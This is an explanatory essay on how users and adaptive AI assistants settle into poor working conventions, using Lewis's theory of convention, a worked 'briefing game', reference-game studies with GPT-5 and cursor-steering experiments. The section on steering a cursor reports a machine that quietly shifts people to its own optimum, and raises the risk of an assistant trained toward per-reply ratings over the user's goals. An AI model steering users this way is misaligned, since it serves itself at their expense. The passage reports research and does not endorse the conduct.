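# Poor conventions that lock in between people and adaptive AI assistants: how to detect them and how to change them

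## What it means for a person and an assistant to be stuck in a poor convention

People who use the same AI assistant for months develop routines with it. The person learns how the assistant responds to requests, the assistant adapts to what the person sends, and they settle into a way of working that nobody planned. Most of these routines are harmless, but some are worse for the person than another routine the pair could have had. These poor routines last because a change helps only if both sides make it.

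Suppose an analyst prepares a monthly sales report with an assistant. She tells it to load the March figures, and it loads them and asks what to do next. She asks for a chart, it asks which kind, and after about thirty exchanges she has her report. She wants the report done quickly and without mistakes. By those standards, it would be better to write one full brief covering the data, the readers, the layout and what to leave out, and then correct the complete draft she gets back. But a full brief is wasted effort if the assistant carries out its first line and then stops to ask a question, and an assistant that answered a one-line instruction with a finished report would mostly be guessing.

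The case is invented, but at least one developer's advice fits it. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* advises programmers to set out the whole task in the first turn, and warns that vague prompts spread over many turns tend to use tokens, the units of text a model processes, less efficiently. The advice is about coding with a model that Anthropic has since superseded, and it includes no measurements. For other work, such as working out a first draft, the user may want short steps.

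### Conventions and equilibria

David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody ever met to agree on what words mean. He started from coordination problems, in which people's interests mostly coincide, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would work. For example, the telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and one person had to call back while the other waited. It became the practice for the original caller to call back, and residents kept to it for a decade or so, until the cut-offs ended. Having the other person call back would have worked almost as well.

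The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's full definition. A regularity R is a convention in a population, for some recurring situation, when these five things are true and are also common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. everybody follows R;
2. everybody expects the others to follow R;
3. people rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
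4. if all of them, or all but one, follow R, everybody prefers that there be no exception;
5. everybody would feel the same way about some rival regularity, R′, which nobody can follow at the same time as R.

A population of two is enough. Lewis's own example is a pair who meet every week and eventually stop naming the place.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition for a person and a language model, and it may be too demanding even for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still a matter of convention. Similarly, the analyst may never have considered that the assistant could take on the entire report. So it seems better to drop the common knowledge condition and keep the rest of the idea. A convention is then a pattern of behaviour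 that each side follows because it expects the other to follow it, where another pattern would also have worked. Some AI researchers use a definition with even fewer conditions. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to work with people who adapt to them, calls every equilibrium of a cooperative game a convention.

An equilibrium is a combination of behaviours from which neither side gains by changing alone, but it need not be a good one. In an example Lewis borrows from Rousseau, hunters would eat well if they all went after a stag, but they split up and catch rabbits. No hunter gains by chasing the stag alone, so catching rabbits is a convention by Lewis's definition, though a poor one. Similarly, a convention between a user and an assistant is poor if it is worse for the user, by the user's own standards, than another convention the pair could reach.

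Each time both sides conform, they add a precedent for next time. "We're here because we're here" is how Lewis sums it up. This gives early accidents a long reach. The analyst may have begun with short instructions because she was only trying the assistant out, or because an older model failed at anything longer. Path dependence is the general name for this, the dependence of where a process ends on its early history. Lock-in is the persistence of a convention because leaving it is costly or needs both sides to move, and not because it is best. (The stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose inferiority economists dispute.)

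### The briefing game

To put rough numbers on the analyst's case, suppose the user and assistant share a single score for each session, so they have no conflict of interest.

| | Assistant works in small steps | Assistant does the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| User gives a short instruction | 3 | 0 |
| User gives a full brief | 1 | 5 |

A carefully written brief that the assistant works through one question at a time gets a 1, and a whole report based on a guess gets a 0.

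Both matching pairs are equilibria, because a change by either party alone lowers the score. With short instructions and small steps, the score falls from 3 to 1 if only the user switches to a full brief, and to 0 if only the assistant switches to the whole task. With full briefs and whole tasks, it falls from 5 to 0 if only the user switches to short instructions, and to 1 if only the assistant switches to small steps.

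Now let the user be unsure. Write *p* for the chance that the assistant does the whole task.

- A full brief earns 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* on average.
- A short instruction earns 0*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p*.

The brief is the better choice when 1 + 4*p* > 3 − 3*p*, or *p* > 2/7 (about 29%). For the assistant, *q* is the chance of a full brief.

- The whole task earns 5*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 5*q*.
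- Small steps earn 1*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*.

Here the whole task is the better choice when *q* > 3/7, about 43%. The assistant needs more confidence than the user does, because a wrong guess at a whole report is worse than a wasted brief.

These thresholds depend on the stakes. If the unwanted whole task were an email to a thousand clients, scored at −11 instead of 0, the assistant would need *q* above 7/9 before acting on its own. Lewis makes the general point that the more confidence people need before they will do their part in an equilibrium, the harder that equilibrium is to reach.

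The assistant reads the message before it acts, so it can answer a full brief with the whole task and a short instruction with a small step. If it were perfectly flexible, the user could end the poor convention alone by writing a full brief once. The figure of 2/7 assumes that the assistant's way of working is already settled when the message arrives. If the assistant never attempts the whole task on a short instruction, then a short instruction always earns 3, and the user should write the brief once the chance that *a full brief* gets the whole task exceeds one half. So both sides hold the convention in place only to the extent that something besides the current message determines how the assistant works.

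What keeps the assistant in a convention depends on how it adapts. Within one conversation, a language model reads the earlier turns, so twenty small steps tend to make a twenty-first more likely, and the effect ends with the conversation. Stored memory carries notes about the user into later conversations, and a note that she likes to approve each step can remain for months after the reason for it has gone. Retraining on user data changes the model itself, usually for many people at once, and no single user can reverse it by behaving differently. The assistant doesn't need beliefs in any rich sense for this to happen. Its "expectation" is whatever in the conversation, the notes or the trained weights makes small steps with this user more likely, and its "gain" is an improvement in the score.

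### Better, safer and still out of reach

Game theorists, following John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, rank equilibria in two ways. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if everyone does better there than in any other equilibrium, and risk dominant if it holds up better when each side is unsure what the other will do. Full briefs with whole tasks are payoff dominant, since each side scores 5 there and 3 with short instructions and small steps. They are also risk dominant. In a game of this size, the test is to multiply what each side loses if it alone switches, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Leaving the full-brief equilibrium loses the user 5 or the assistant 4, a product of 20. Leaving the small-steps equilibrium loses the user 2 or the assistant 3, a product of 6. Expected scores favor the same equilibrium when each side thinks the other equally likely to do either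 thing. The user then expects 3 from a full brief and 1.5 from a short instruction, and the assistant expects 2.5 from doing the whole task and 2 from small steps.

In many stag hunts the better equilibrium is the riskier one, which can explain why the hunters settle for rabbits. Here the better equilibrium is also the safer one, but the pair can still fail to reach it. Calling it safer assumes even odds on what the other party will do, which is reasonable only for two parties with no history. The analyst has a year of history with the assistant, and her estimate of *p* is close to zero.

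A simple learning rule shows how strongly that history can hold a pair in place. In "fictitious play", each side looks at how often the other has chosen each option so far and makes the best reply to that record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players who follow this rule and enter a strict equilibrium, one where any lone departure lowers the payoff, stay in it forever. Both equilibria of the briefing game are strict. Suppose the pair has had twenty sessions of short instructions and small steps, and the assistant now starts doing the whole task regardless. The assistant would have to do this for nine sessions, each scoring 0, before the record (9 in 29) passed 2/7 and the user replied with a full brief. If the user switched first, she would have to write sixteen full briefs, each scoring 1, before the assistant began doing the whole task.

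It also doesn't help if both sides adjust at once, each responding to what the other did last time. Suppose the user writes a full brief and the assistant works in small steps, which scores 1. The user then gives up on briefs just as the assistant switches to whole tasks, and the score falls to 0. When both adjust again, they return to a full brief and small steps, with a score of 1. Biswas and colleagues warn more generally that when a person and an agent both adapt, the interaction may oscillate or drift without settling on any convention.

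Real users are not this mechanical, and the analyst could just tell the assistant what she would like from now on. Lewis thought explicit agreement was an especially good way to produce matching expectations. But he also noticed that people do without it when they are already satisfied with their expectations, and a routine that scores 3 every month gives nobody much reason to discuss changing it.

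The same thresholds determine how a pair with no history starts. If *p* begins below 2/7 and *q* below 3/7, the two go straight into small steps. If both begin above their thresholds, they go straight to full briefs and whole tasks. Otherwise, they mismatch at first and do some learning. If all starting expectations were equally likely, about 12% of pairs would land in the poor convention at once and about 41% in the good one.

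People in laboratories are less predictable than that. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had students play sixteen different stag hunts in each of fifteen rounds, never with the same partner twice. They describe each game by its basin of attraction, the highest chance of the partner playing safe at which the better option is still worth choosing. In the briefing game, the basin is 4/7 (0.57) for the assistant and 5/7 (0.71) for the user. In the students' game with a basin of 0.565, where the better equilibrium was also risk dominant, 57% chose the better option in the last round, but one session climbed above 90% and another fell below 20%. In two games with basins just under 0.7, about 96% chose it. So a narrow margin of safety does not ensure that people choose the better option, though a wide one helps a great deal. The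 students did better when they faced only one game at a time, which suggests that the setting partly caused the split between sessions. They were also strangers, so they had no shared past to overcome.

### Three patterns that look alike in a log

Many pages of short instructions and small steps can have quite different causes. We can use the game to tell these causes apart by asking what would happen if only one side changed.

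In a true convention, things get worse if only one side changes. If the analyst writes a full brief, her assistant still responds with a string of questions, because it has a stored note about approving each step. The assistant can't start doing more on its own either, because her short instructions don't give it enough information.

A poor convention is different from a habit of the user alone. Suppose the assistant would do the whole task if the user sent a full brief, but she doesn't send one because she never has. She would gain by changing alone, so this is not an equilibrium. The only thing the assistant's designer might need to fix is the user's knowledge of what the assistant can do.

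When the problem is an outdated assumption, only the assistant has to change, so correcting it is enough. The user already writes full briefs, or would as soon as they seemed useful, but the assistant still behaves as it did when she was new to it. The log can look the same as it would under a poor convention, because if the assistant responds to a full brief by asking one question at a time, the log will be full of the user's short answers.

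Sometimes the task forces a person and an assistant into a pattern. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that depends on the rules of a task from behaviour that depends on the partner. In its simplest game, two players score only by pulling the same arm of a slot machine, and only if that arm pays. Every sensible pair ends up on the same arm when only one pays. Pairs have a convention only when two arms pay, because different pairs then settle on different arms. The same comparison is possible across an assistant's users. If nearly all of them approve each step before the assistant deletes files, the danger of deleting files probably explains the pattern.

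The hardest case to rule out is a user who simply likes small steps. An experiment with human groups suggests how easily repeated behavior can be mistaken for the effect of precedent. Omar Al-Ubaydli's *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past* (2011) had groups of seven play a stag hunt twice, then split them into threes for a last round. All six of the small groups that had reached the bad equilibrium by themselves stayed in it. In other sessions, four of the seven players were computers, which set the precedent at random and then left. Only three of the ten groups that inherited a bad precedent this way kept it. People who chose the safe option at the outset were also more averse to risk, so part of what looked like the effect of history was a lasting preference.

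The numbers are small, and the people in the computer sessions knew that the players who had set the bad precedent were gone, which gave them a reason to expect something new. Even so, a designer who treats a year of unbroken small steps as proof of lock-in is probably overcounting lock-in, because users who settled into small steps by themselves are more likely than others to choose them again.

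## How people and language models form conventions, or fail to

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people form conventions, mostly with one laboratory game, and in the last few years researchers have had language models play it too. The game is very different from a task like a monthly sales report, but it lets the experimenter see on every turn whether the message was understood and how many words it took.

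### The repeated reference game

Two players see the same pictures, each in a different order. One player, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, picks the one she thinks it is. Both then find out whether she was right. They go through the set several times. The pictures are often tangrams, figures made from a few geometric shapes. Tangrams have no standard names, so the pair has to make up their own.

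*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) reports that when one person (the director) repeatedly describes the same items for another (the matcher) to identify, the director usually keeps dropping words and rarely brings in new ones, while the matcher gets more accurate. Descriptions get shorter outside the laboratory too. A first-time visitor needs to be told which building and floor the patio is on, but by the second visit "the patio" is enough.

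The short name is a convention, since another name would have worked, and it can be a poor one. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a 1996 finding by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark that once two people had settled on a way of referring to something, they could keep to it even when a more efficient one was available. So conventions can persist to some degree even between two people who could easily discuss them.

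Not everyone forms conventions this readily. About a third of the human directors whom Hua and colleagues recruited kept changing their descriptions, some because they thought the instructions required it, and the researchers excluded this group from the human benchmark. The human figures in this literature therefore sometimes slightly overstate how readily people form conventions.

### What carries over from one partner to the next

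Someone who says "the patio" to one visitor can't assume that the next will understand it, but she doesn't start from nothing either. Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, explain this with beliefs at two levels. Write φₖ for what partner *k* means by each word, and Θ for what people in the community generally mean. After seeing partner *k*'s behaviour, Dₖ, the learner updates both beliefs by Bayes' rule:

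P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

The first factor on the right is how well a set of meanings explains what this partner did. The second is how likely a member of the community is to have those meanings, and the third is how plausible that picture of the community was to begin with.

In the simulations, a number represents how well each word fits each picture. The community's number has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each partner's number varies around the community's, also with variance 1. If the learner knew one partner's number exactly, the best guess for the next partner's would be half of it, because a surprising value could equally well come from the partner or from the community. After *n* partners who agree, the fraction is *n*/(*n* + 1), or two thirds after two partners and three quarters after three. The simulated listener had only four trials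 with each partner, so its estimates were less certain and it carried over less to the next partner. Its accuracy started at 50% with the first partner, fell nearly back to 50% with the second, and started at about 75% with the fourth.

The same model explains why descriptions get shorter. A speaker weighs the chance of being understood against the effort of using more words. She uses extra words while she is unsure how her partner will interpret a short name, and drops them once she is confident.

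Hawkins and colleagues then tested the model on 92 people in groups of four. Each person played sixteen trials with each of the other three. Accuracy rose over the trials with each partner and dropped at each change of partner, but first attempts with a new partner improved from one partner to the next. Descriptions got shorter over the trials with each partner and longer again at each change, but they started shorter with each new partner. A learner who kept one common record for all partners would show no drop in accuracy at the changes, and a learner who kept entirely separate records would show no improvement in first attempts.

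For the user of an AI assistant, the "community" presumably includes the other assistants she has used. If three earlier chatbots handled long briefs badly, the model implies that the analyst will give a fourth one short instructions from the first day. In the briefing game, her *p* would start below 2/7 with an assistant she has never met. This is an extrapolation, since everybody in the experiment played with other people, but it would mean that a poor convention can outlast the assistant that caused it.

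### GPT-5 with human partners

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran the tangram game with pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each covered the same ten figures once. The partners took turns as director. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the human players, plus some on how to format its answers. The researchers didn't tell players whether their partner was a person or a model. They kept data from 109 participants, all students.

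| Pair | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |

The model pairs started about as badly as the mixed pairs but, surprisingly, reached 86% accuracy by the second block and ended up more accurate than the human pairs. They also reused more of their earlier wording than the human pairs did, but their descriptions never got shorter. So two GPT-5 models can settle on a stable way of referring to things, as can two people, but a person and GPT-5 had trouble doing it together.

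Part of the trouble was that people and models tended to use different kinds of description. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of descriptions when two people played, but only 5% when two models played. The models' other descriptions mostly or partly spelled out the geometry. In mixed games, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which reduced the pressure to settle on short names.

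An analysis that Jones and colleagues had not planned in advance suggests a possible mechanism. Normally, a description that works sets a precedent for the next one. For every combination of director and matcher except one, the next description of a figure stayed closer to the last one when the last one had succeeded. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where success made no detectable difference. A person in that position gains little from learning what the model's descriptions mean, because the model may not reuse a description that worked.

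In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the problem was only one of style. They wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed pairs under this prompt with 39 under the original prompt and 32 human pairs. The new prompt brought message length down to the human level and made GPT-5's wording sensitive to earlier success. Accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs, as did the reuse of earlier wording. Still, 59% of the people who played with this version thought it was human.

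Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret the pictures in compatible ways, as well as be able to repeat each other's words. This fits the hierarchical account quite well. Two copies of one model share expectations about what words mean, while a person's expectations come from other people. The model pairs scored 56% in the first block, so shared expectations evidently didn't let them understand each other immediately, but those expectations may have helped both copies learn the same thing from feedback.

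Mixed pairs in this study were still improving steadily when the game ended, gaining roughly four percentage points per block. At that rate they would have needed about six more blocks to match the human pairs' 93%, but we don't know whether they would have kept improving or levelled off. These pairs were forming conventions slowly and badly, which is a different problem from lock-in, and more practice might have been enough for some of them.

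### Shorter messages and better understanding

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) got worse results from a similar game in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They studied large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take in pictures as well as text. The pictures showed baskets, and partners kept the same roles throughout and could chat freely. Over four rounds, only the human pairs became more accurate, from 80% to above 90%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round.

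The transcripts show some of the reasons accuracy fell. GPT-5.2 sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, and in later rounds it sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. Some of the human matchers asked clarifying questions at first but stopped when the questions didn't help. This matters to designers of assistants because a user who has stopped asking won't notice if a later model starts answering properly. The falling accuracy is not lock-in, though, because the pair had no stable way of working to lock in.

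The two teams then shared several members on a follow-up study. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the baskets and varied the prompt, using only pairs of models. One prompt asked for descriptions that were informative but concise. The other, adapted from Jones and colleagues' humanlike prompt, told the director to keep track of its descriptions and shorten them. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words a round and the newer GPT-5.5 about 710, with little reduction over time. The second prompt cut those totals by 63% and 76%, and GPT-5.5 was still 97.5% accurate in the last round. So these models can shorten a repeated description, but they don't work out from a general request for brevity that a shared history lets them say less. (The two prompts also differed in format and in how they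 told the models to interact, so the instruction to shorten may not deserve all the credit.)

Accuracy was high under both prompts, unlike in the first basket study. The models' context now included pictures from earlier rounds, whereas before it had only the text of what the partners had said. The researchers had also corrected their code, so it's hard to tell which change raised accuracy. But a model without the earlier pictures can't check what "the one from last time" looked like, and it seems unfair to attribute the resulting errors to a poor ability to form conventions.

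Training is an alternative to prompting. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had a model write four candidate descriptions of each target picture and had a second model guess the picture from each description. They then trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that was longer or failed. The training used no examples of people forming conventions.

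The trained model then played with human matchers. In games with photographs, its messages shrank by 41% over the game while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages shrank by 29% and success rose by 27%. The model needed to learn from both success and brevity. A model that learned from success alone became 7% wordier over the game, and a simulated matcher paired with a model that learned from brevity alone performed close to chance.

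These results are more encouraging for mixed pairs than the tangram results with GPT-5. The comparison is imperfect, because these games had four pictures where Jones and colleagues used ten. The model also always described the pictures, so it never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed, which GPT-5 had trouble doing. But the results do suggest why telling a model to be brief was not enough. The humanlike prompt called for short descriptions whether or not the partner understood them, while the training rewarded a short description only if it worked.

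### Who adapts to whom

If one side does all the adapting, the other side's first habit becomes the pair's convention. In *Human Alignment* (2025), Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues looked for this one-sided adaptation in a word game. Two players each write a word, see both words, and try again, without reusing a word, until they write the same one. Twenty people played with GPT-4o and with each other, and the researchers sometimes misled them about which kind of partner they had.

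Games with GPT-4o took 8.4 rounds on average and games between people took 6.4, though pairs of both kinds succeeded about equally often. People also chose words less closely related to the partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. It made no detectable difference whether the label said "human" or "AI", so people seem to have been reacting to how the partner played. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards the person's word more than a human would, and that people responded by staying where they were and letting it come to them. (GPT-4o may also just favour different words from most people, which would slow the game down by itself.)

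Logs of real use show a similar imbalance. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, all with the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The measure of convergence is how much more often one side uses a word right after the other has used it than it does in general:

P(B uses the word | A just used it) − P(B uses the word)

For common nouns in English, the difference was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. In two collections of dialogue between people, it was 10 to 13. So users echoed ChatGPT about as much as people echo each other, and ChatGPT echoed its users far more. Some of this echoing is bound to come from shared subject matter, since a question about contracts needs an answer about contracts.

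This result is compatible with the finding that GPT-5 ignored the names people proposed, because the two studies measured different things. Blevins counted words repeated in the very next reply, whereas a convention in the tangram game has to last until the same figure reappears, about ten turns later. A model can be very good at repeating a user's words immediately but poor at reusing them later, so a user who hears her own words repeated may overestimate how much she and the model have agreed on.

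People adapt their language to chatbots in some ways but not others. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups of messages did not differ significantly in how informative they were. In *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of short navigation tasks, users did not generally shift towards the chatbot's style, though the exchanges may have been too brief for that.

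People seem to adopt wording that helps the model understand them. Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, in which one partner described a pattern and the other placed the pieces. When the model placed the pieces, it had ID numbers for them that the person couldn't see. Once it had mentioned a number, people often began using the numbers too. An instruction like "put ID0 on 0,0" is short and hard to misread. But the person then has to remember which number goes with which piece or ask for a list, and GPT-4.1 kept writing full descriptions next to the numbers, so people had no less to read.

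This may be a poor convention that the user adopted for the assistant's benefit, but the researchers didn't test whether people would have done better with short names like "the checkerboard". The pairs' accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles. In one puzzle, a person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when that piece came up in the next puzzle.

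### Separating the task from the partner

To change a convention without damaging the work, an assistant must be able to tell which parts of its behaviour come from the convention and which from the task. The analyst's assistant, for example, could stop asking about every chart, but it should still check that it has loaded the right month. Shih and colleagues' slot-machine game separates these two kinds of behaviour, and they also built a learning agent that stores them in different places.

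Their agent has one task module, which it uses with everybody, and a separate partner module for each partner. Each module assigns a probability to every action. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose there are four arms and only the first and third give a reward. The task module gives these two arms a probability of ½ each and the others 0. If a partner's module gives the four arms 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the products are 0.05, 0, 0.2 and 0, and the agent pulls the third arm 80% of the time. The partner module can therefore change how often the agent pulls each rewarded arm, but it can't make the agent pull an unrewarded one.

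The multiplication alone doesn't guarantee that each kind of knowledge ends up in the right module, so Shih and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever the task module's probabilities differ from the agent's average behaviour across all its partners. The task module then holds what the agent does with everyone, and the partner modules hold what it does differently with each partner. When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task module and starts a new partner module. It keeps the partner modules and retrains the task module when the task is new.

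People seem to carry conventions over in much the same way. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play the arm-pulling game and then switch to a changed version. The pairs mostly coordinated on the first try when the same two arms gave rewards as before, but did worse when the two rewarding arms were not the same. By analogy, if the analyst moves from sales reports to budget reports, she will probably keep using her short instructions.

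The agent learned faster with new partners than the alternatives that Shih and colleagues tried, but nearly all of those partners were simulated, and the hand-designed ones never changed their behavior. The agent was meant to adapt to whatever convention a partner had, good or bad. The averaging also poses a risk for a designer who wants to change conventions. If all the users in the training data give short instructions, the best response to each of them is to work in small steps, and the task module will learn to do so as though the task required it.

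## How mutual adaptation can settle on a poor outcome

A learner that improves by trial and error stops changing when nothing it tries helps any more. If its surroundings stay the same, it has usually found a reasonable solution by then. Two learners that adapt to each other can stop much too early, because each tests only its own changes, and an improvement may require both to change at once.

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found this in physical movement. They had people play movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, in which each player tried to keep effort low. Pairs mostly ended up at outcomes that neither player could improve alone. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, that person found the cooperative outcome. People were therefore able to find the better outcome, but two separate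 learners mostly didn't. (The players' interests partly conflicted, which makes cooperation harder than it should be for a user and an assistant who want the same thing.)

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

The equilibria of the briefing game are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing while the other stays put. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads and makes its choice anticipating the other's best reply.

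Suppose a person chooses a number *h* and a machine chooses a number *m*. The person's cost is H(*h*, *m*) and the machine's is M(*h*, *m*). Each tries to keep its own cost low.

- The pair (hᴺ, mᴺ) is a Nash equilibrium if hᴺ minimises H(*h*, mᴺ) over all *h*, and mᴺ minimises M(hᴺ, *m*) over all *m*.
- For a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person, let R(*h*) be the machine's best reply to *h*, the *m* that minimises M(*h*, *m*). Then hˢ minimises H(*h*, R(*h*)) over all *h*, and mˢ = R(hˢ).

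In the Nash definition, the person treats the machine's choice as fixed, while in the Stackelberg definition, she knows the machine will change its choice when she changes hers.

In the briefing game, a user who leads writes a full brief because she knows the assistant will respond by doing the whole task, and the pair scores 5. More generally, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two players share one goal, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever player leads.

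A Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome even when both sides share a goal. If full briefs and whole tasks scored 500 instead of 5, short instructions and small steps would still be an equilibrium, because either side would still lower the score by changing alone. A single planner choosing for both sides would switch to full briefs and whole tasks. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating the two situations as the same, because a game with one shared payoff is an ordinary optimisation problem for a central planner but not for independent learners, who each choose only their own actions.

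### Steering a cursor against an adaptive machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested which equilibrium people reach with a machine that adapts to them. Chasnov and colleagues published the study in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. They ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Each person moved a cursor left or right to choose *h*, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar showed the person's cost, which also depended on a number *m* that the machine chose out of sight. The costs were:

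H(*h*, *m*) = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

M(*h*, *m*) = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The machine's best reply is *m* = *h*, and the person's is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. Both equations hold only when *m* = *h* = −0.2, so the game has one Nash equilibrium. If the person knows that the machine will copy her, she can substitute *m* = *h* into her cost function. Her cost is then 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. The costs below follow from the two functions.

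| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| An outcome nobody settles on | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.010 |

The last row is an added example in which both sides would do better than in any of the first three rows, but neither would stay there. With *m* at 0.2, the person does better by moving *h* to about −0.07, and with *h* at 0.1, the machine does better by moving *m* to 0.1. Chasnov and colleagues confirm that, among the equilibria they studied, only the machine's optimum leaves no way to make one side better off without hurting the other.

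In the experiment on speed, the machine adjusted *m* sixty times a second to reduce its own cost, at one of seven rates. At the slowest rate, *m* stayed at −0.2. At a rate of 0.003, the machine took about four seconds to close half the gap to the person's number, and at the fastest rate it matched that number immediately. People ended up near the Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the fastest. Under the cost functions, the person's cost is 44% lower at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, while the machine's cost is the same.

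The machine's speed matters because of how people explore. If the machine is slow, a person who nudges the cursor sees only the effect of her own move. If it is fast, what she sees already includes its response, so she learns what happens when she leads. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who only followed the slope of her cost, with *m* held fixed, would end up at the same place whatever the machine's speed. The slowest machine was not learning, however, so the clearest Nash result comes from people adapting to a fixed partner that the researchers had placed at the Nash value.

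In the other two experiments, the machine followed a policy, meaning a rule for responding to the person. It set *m* to a multiple of *h*, starting from *m* = *h*, and revised the rule ten times.

In one of them, the machine shifted its rule slightly between two twenty-second trials, measured how the person reacted, and chose its best rule given that reaction. The person then adapted to the new rule, and the cycle repeated. Play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the third row of the table, where each side predicts the other correctly. This was better for people but worse for the machine, even though it had chosen its best rule at every step.

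In the last experiment, the machine didn't model the person. It tried two slightly different rules, compared its own cost under each, and moved towards the one that lowered its cost. This took play to the machine's optimum, where the predicted rule is *m* = (5/11)*h* and the person's best response is *h* = 0. Her cost there is 0.096, up from 0.080 at the start of the experiment but still well below the Nash figure. She never made a mistake. Any cursor movement she tried would have made the bar taller, because the machine's rule had changed the effect of her movements. A user in that position can't discover the problem by experimenting with her own behaviour.

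The machine could do this without information about what people wanted, and in a variation it steered them to nine different targets. (Robots can use similar influence to guide people to better goals, as a later section describes.) The risk with an assistant is that it is trained toward something other than what the user wants, such as a high rating for each reply when she cares about the finished report. We don't know how far the result applies to assistants, because the game had one number per side, instant feedback and sessions of about ten minutes.

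### What people can see of their own costs

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on speed with new costs and up to two numbers per side, with 30 people in each version. They again found that faster adaptation moved play from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium and lowered people's costs.

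They also showed one group a grid of 49 shaded dots giving their cost at nearby cursor positions, instead of a circle showing only their current cost. The extra information moved people's play back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. The grid was accurate only while the machine stayed where it was, so it showed people how to respond to the machine's current behaviour but not how the machine would react. An assistant that shows the analyst which of her current prompts work best could have a similar effect, because it would score them all on the assumption that it will keep working in small steps.

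However, the comparison is confounded because the game ran at 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, then at most of the rates it adapted two and a half times more slowly for people who saw the grid. Slower adaptation by itself moves play towards the Nash equilibrium, so the grid may explain only part of the difference.

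### Stable people and quick assistants

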